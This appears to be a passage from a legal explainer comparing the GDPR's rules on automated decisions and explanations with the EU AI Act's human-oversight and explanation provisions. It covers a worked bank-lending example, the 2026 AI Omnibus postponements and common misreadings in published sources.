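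The Court held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives a genuine right to an explanation. Even when the system is complex, the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could say that the applicant would have passed with one missed payment instead of three.

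Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal either. If a controller believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
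|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The data subject | Any affected person who meets the conditions |
| Whom to ask | The controller | The deployer |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions under Article 22, with or without AI | Significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk Annex III system (except critical infrastructure), even if a human decides |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
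| Start date | 25 May 2018 | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |

Scholars disagree about how much Article 86 adds, partly because they long disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, so some doubted that it created such a right and saw Article 86 as filling a large gap. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* weakens that view, since people subject to a solely automated decision can already use the GDPR to demand much of what Article 86 offers.

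What Article 86 of the AI Act adds to the GDPR is clearest when a human decides with the help of a high-risk system. If an employee of the phone company had weighed CK's score and then refused the contract, the company might owe an explanation under Article 86 that it would not owe under GDPR Article 15(1)(h). The agency could still owe its own explanation of the score, because after SCHUFA the score itself can count as an automated decision. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, an article from a Polish university press, likewise uses GDPR Article 22 as the starting point for examining what Article 86 adds and what risks its use may carry.

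### The new dates and whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It amended Article 113 to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 14 and 26. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU said it delayed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

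Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not postpone. The original *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and makes no exception for Article 86. On that basis, Article 86 formally applies already. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming a blanket postponement and advises checking each provision's date.

The right to explanation in Article 86 probably has little or no practical effect yet. It depends on the system being "high-risk", and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. One could object that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the AI Omnibus does not expressly postpone.

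Article 111(2) is a harder obstacle because it covers high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before the Chapter III rules begin. The Act applies to the operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Only Article 5 applies regardless. Every Annex III system in use today predates December 2027, so on a literal reading no bank or employer yet owes an explanation under Article 86. A claimant could argue that the grace period exists to give providers time, as the preamble puts it, and should not take a right away from individuals, but the wording makes that argument difficult.

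The same rule may delay the right well beyond 2027. If a bank keeps an old scoring system without significant design changes, its customers may have no claim under Article 86 even in 2029. Old systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For now, a person refused a loan by software alone can ask for an explanation under GDPR Article 15(1)(h). If a loan officer made the decision with the help of a score, it may be better to ask the agency that calculated the score.

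## Common mix-ups and how to check them

One lending example can test most of the mistakes people make about the two laws. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 consumer loan applications a month (all numbers are invented). An AI system scores each applicant. Based on the score alone, the bank's software approves 6,000 applications and refuses 3,000. A loan officer handles the other 1,000 and follows the score in 990 of them.

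### What each law requires of the bank

| Applications | GDPR, now and after 2027 | AI Act now | AI Act from 2 December 2027, for a new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 automatic approvals | Article 22 probably applies, so the bank needs an exception and safeguards | No high-risk duties yet | Human oversight and notice to applicants; an explanation only if the applicant sees an adverse impact |
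| 3,000 automatic refusals | Article 22 applies; the bank also owes an explanation on request | No high-risk duties yet | Human oversight and notice; the explanation still comes mainly from the GDPR |
| 1,000 handled by the officer | Article 22 applies if the officer adds nothing, or if the score itself counts as a decision (SCHUFA) | No high-risk duties yet | Human oversight, notice and an explanation under Article 86 |

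The GDPR column stays the same after 2027 unless the Data Omnibus changes Article 22. The column includes approvals because Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, and a loan contract has legal effects. Approved applicants seldom complain, but one who got a poor interest rate might.

The AI Act does not prohibit any of these decisions, now or later. For now, the Act requires the bank to support its staff's AI literacy, a duty the European Union softened in the AI Omnibus.

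If the bank adopts a new scoring system after the change, it will also have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these checks begin on 2 December 2027. If the bank keeps its present system without significant design changes, the last column may stay empty, as confirmed in *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

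The officer's 1,000 applications are the hardest to classify. At about 50 per working day, the officer has just under ten minutes for each, which is enough to look at more than the score. The ten departures from the score show that the officer can overrule it, but not that the officer examined the other 990 cases. How to read the 99% agreement depends on which applications the officer receives. It looks suspicious if they are borderline cases, where the score is least informative, but may be quite normal if they are applications with a missing document. Depending on whether the officer really reviews the cases, the bank takes 9,000 solely automated decisions a month or as many as 9,990.

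The score also determines who reaches a human. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a similar arrangement at the UK Home Office, which used a tool from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials scrutinised applicants rated high-risk more closely. The Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them, but agreed to stop using it before a court could hear the case.

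### Two variations

If the bank dropped the AI system and refused everyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income, a limit its credit department chose, the refusals would still be solely automated decisions under Article 22. The AI Act would no longer apply, because applying a fixed rule involves no inference. If a model had derived the 40% limit from past loans, it would be less clear whether the Act applied.

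The opposite case is an AI system that closes valves in a gas network when the pressure becomes dangerous. It processes no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply. It is high-risk under the AI Act because it is a safety component in the gas supply. From December 2027, people must be able to oversee and stop new systems of this kind. Customers cannot ask for an explanation under Article 86 because, as the law firm Steptoe notes, that right excludes safety components in gas supply. The AI Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a system that only made the network more efficient would probably fall outside the definition.

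Article 14 of the AI Act can apply to a system that makes no decisions about people, which suggests that it doesn't give people a right to a human decision.

### "The AI Act bans fully automated decisions"

EURES, the EU-backed network that helps people find work across Europe, published a clear example of this error on 27 August 2026. Its article *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* states that the AI Act forbids AI tools to make the final decision on a hire without "a qualified human in the loop". The Act contains no such rule, and nothing else in the article corrects the statement. A disclaimer adds that EURES articles do not necessarily reflect the Commission's view.

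The next day, The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) repeated the supposed ban and attributed it to a Commission statement. EURES lists a Commission department as co-author, so the attribution is understandable. Both articles also gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, although the AI Omnibus had postponed those duties a month before the articles appeared.

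The ban may have begun as advice in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*, a guest post from March 2026. The post advises staffing firms that AI "should" not have the last word on placing, rejecting or evaluating someone unless a qualified human is in the loop. EURES does not cite the post, so the connection is an inference, but both texts use the phrase about a qualified human and list almost the same duties in the same order. They also give the same August date, which was still correct in March.

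By about 1 September, *Do the EU's New AI Hiring Rules Ask More Than Good Interviewing*, from the recruitment training company SocialTalent, had repeated the EURES guidance on another site. Its version was more accurate because it required only that a person be able to intervene.

"Human in the loop" is often just loose wording. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, uses the phrase for the Act's requirement, but also correctly describes the requirement as "a human who can override the system". In College Recruiter (2026), an article on whether CV-ranking tools were about to become illegal in the EU, Milos Eric of the job platform OysterLink correctly said they would more likely count as high-risk.

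The AI Act does not ban fully automated decisions. Under the Act, the bank may keep making 9,000 of them a month, provided that people can oversee the system once the duties apply.

### "Article 14 gives people a right to human review"

No official body, news outlet or law firm seems to have published this claim and cited Article 14 for it. The claim more commonly appears without naming Article 14. For example, a EURES article lists a right to ask for a human to review a hiring decision, and the only law it names is the AI Act. The Brussels Times repeats this.

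The right comes from the GDPR and covers only fully automated decisions, not every hiring decision. The EURES list is therefore too broad, though a jobseeker who followed it after an automated rejection would be making the correct request.

Compliance vendors sometimes conflate the AI Act with the GDPR. GDPR Local's *Automated Decision-Making and Regulatory Legislation in AI Systems*, updated in September 2025, claims that both require "accessible mechanisms for individuals to challenge automated decisions". The AI Act lets people complain to an authority, but it does not oblige a bank, for example, to hear an appeal.

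If a bank's AI system refuses a credit application without human involvement, the applicant should cite GDPR Article 22(3) to get a human review. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing the system be able to reverse the refusal, but the applicant cannot use it to make them do so. If a bank officer properly considered the application before it was refused, neither law gives the applicant a right to review by a second person, though consumer credit law may.

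### "Complying with Article 14 takes care of Article 22"

The claim that one human oversight arrangement could deal with both the EU AI Act and GDPR Article 22 is partly right. Freshfields argued in November 2024 that meaningful human oversight by the deployer may be enough to stop a decision from being fully automated.

The argument holds if the overseer meets the GDPR's tests for meaningful involvement: they consider the individual application before the bank decides, see more than the score, and are free to depart from it. It may well hold for the officer's 1,000 applications. Even then, the bank has avoided Article 22 rather than satisfied it, because the decision is no longer solely automated.

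Having staff monitor only the refusal rates may satisfy the AI Act, but Article 22 still applies to all 3,000 automatic refusals because nobody considered the individual applicants.

Human oversight can also fail when a person sees each case. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (2025) interviewed people who work with high-risk AI and concluded that human oversight is "not a blanket solution", because overseers may rely too much on the system or miss its mistakes. McClune cites the extreme example of OpenAI contractors who lost their jobs because they had used AI to grade the AI's answers. A bank that wants to rely on the Freshfields argument therefore needs evidence of what its officer does, which a job description won't provide.

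GDPR Article 22 restricts decisions made without a human but permits them under its exceptions. Compliance Kit's vendor guide, *GDPR + EU AI Act for AI Applications*, overlooks this when it claims that Article 22 and the AI Act both require human oversight and recommends "design once, document twice". The guide does insist that reviewers have real authority, so following it might work in some cases.

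The two duties can also fall on different companies. Article 14 of the AI Act binds the provider, while GDPR Article 22 binds the controller, which for a purchased scoring tool is usually the bank. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, points out that Article 22 does not follow the AI Act's split between developer and deployer, and gives the example of Uber, which built its own system and still owed meaningful human involvement. A vendor's Article 14 paperwork cannot show that the bank's officer reads the files.

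Some people may make the reverse mistake of assuming that Article 22 cannot apply to a system that is low-risk under the AI Act, although clear published examples of this mistake are hard to find. The bank with the 40% rule is a counterexample, because it refuses people automatically without using an AI system.

### "Article 22 is an absolute ban"

Explicit statements that Article 22 has no exceptions are also hard to find, though short summaries do omit the exceptions. For instance, the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 notice on the Uber fine refers to the prohibition of fully automated decisions. This wording is loose at most, because the Court of Justice also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Palmiotto's wording is safer, saying that Article 22 "generally prohibits" these decisions and allows them in three limited cases.

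The bank's 3,000 refusals may therefore be lawful. The contract exception may not apply, because the bank already has an officer who decides some applications and could hire more. Explicit consent looks more promising if applicants have a real choice, such as between an automated answer in a minute and an officer's answer in three days. The bank would also have to let refused applicants contest the result with a human reviewer.

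Readers should also check which country's law a statement describes. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) reports that the United Kingdom has permitted significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards, unless they involve special category data. A British lawyer who says such decisions are generally allowed may be describing UK law correctly.

### "The delay to the AI Act also delayed the limit on automated decisions"

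The AI Omnibus does not amend the GDPR, including Article 22. Its full title lists the regulations it amends, which are the AI Act and two others, on civil aviation and machinery.

No official, news outlet or law firm appears to have made the claim outright, but some wording comes close. The careers newsletter Scalis suggests that part of a jobseeker's evaluation may be "a score nobody has to explain until December 2027". This is an aside in advice about interviews and may just be careless. In the EU, the GDPR already entitles a candidate to an explanation if the score alone led to the rejection. The National Law Review warned in July 2026 against viewing the AI Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation, so lawyers evidently expected some misunderstanding.

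The University of Turku's careers page *Using AI in your job search* correctly tells applicants that the GDPR already covers automated decisions and that employers' AI Act duties come later, but its date for those duties, August 2026, is now wrong. Data protection authorities are not waiting for the AI Act. According to Privacy Track, their 2027 joint enforcement action, the sixth in a series, will cover automated recruitment.

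The bank's refused applicants can therefore use Article 22 today. They would have the same rights if the EU postponed the AI Act again.

### "Article 86 created the first right to an explanation"

Until the Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the GDPR contains no true right to explanation. That view is now much harder to maintain, although *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article, still calls that right contested and reads the GDPR as granting mainly rights to information. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025, 14 months before the formal start date of Article 86 of the AI Act, and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

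The other version of the error is to read Article 86 as covering only fully automated decisions. No clear example from a news outlet, official or law firm has been found. An AI-generated summary on DATUREX's *Art. 86 AI Act* page calls the right "A GDPR Article 22 enhancement", which could suggest this reading but is too vague to count as wrong.

In the lending example, Article 86 of the AI Act would add most for the applicants whose cases the officer handles, because the 3,000 people refused automatically can already demand an explanation under the GDPR.

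### Why people confuse the two laws

No study seems to have measured how common these errors are, and the causes below are inferences from the examples.

Shared vocabulary is probably the main cause of mix-ups. Article 22 of the GDPR mentions "human intervention" and Article 14 of the AI Act mentions "human oversight", and both sound like a promise that a person will decide. Freshfields discusses the two articles under one heading, human oversight. The word "transparency" causes similar confusion. In a software vendor's blog post, *Automatic decisions with AI*, Laura (2026) says the AI Act requires companies to tell users how their data are used, which is a GDPR duty. Laura also wrongly claims that the GDPR forbids all processing without consent.

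The laws also apply to the same products. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a tool that screens 500 CVs overnight and gives a manager a shortlist of ten. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten. Several laws cover the tool, so a manager who hears "the rules require a human" may not know which law this means. The GDPR problem is probably most serious for the 490 candidates whose CVs the manager never saw.

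Compliance tables may add to the confusion. Fazlioglu places Article 14 of the AI Act beside Article 22 of the GDPR in a chart of the laws' "interplays". Both entries are accurate, but a hurried reader could assume that articles listed side by side are equivalent.

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus and the Data Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and people call both of them the "Digital Omnibus". Only the AI Omnibus has become law, so someone who reads that "the Digital Omnibus" has passed could easily and wrongly think that Article 22 has changed. The IAPP reported in June 2026 that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, which may help.

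### A checklist for new claims

1. Find the article of law behind the claim and read it. Another summary may only repeat the same mistake.
2. Check the date and the country. Pages written before 27 July 2026 usually give the old AI Act dates, and British law differs.
3. Separate law from advice. "Should" often marks a recommendation, while "can't" and "must" need a legal source.
4. Ask whether a human played a meaningful part in a significant decision about a person. If not, apply GDPR Article 22 and its exceptions, whatever the system's category under the AI Act.
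5. Ask whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act and whether its duties have begun. If so, people must be able to oversee it, but they need not decide every case.
6. If the claim concerns biometric identification or crime prediction, check the AI Act's special limits before rejecting it.
7. Work out who can invoke the rule. A company's duty to design or supervise a system does not automatically give the person affected a right to a human decision.
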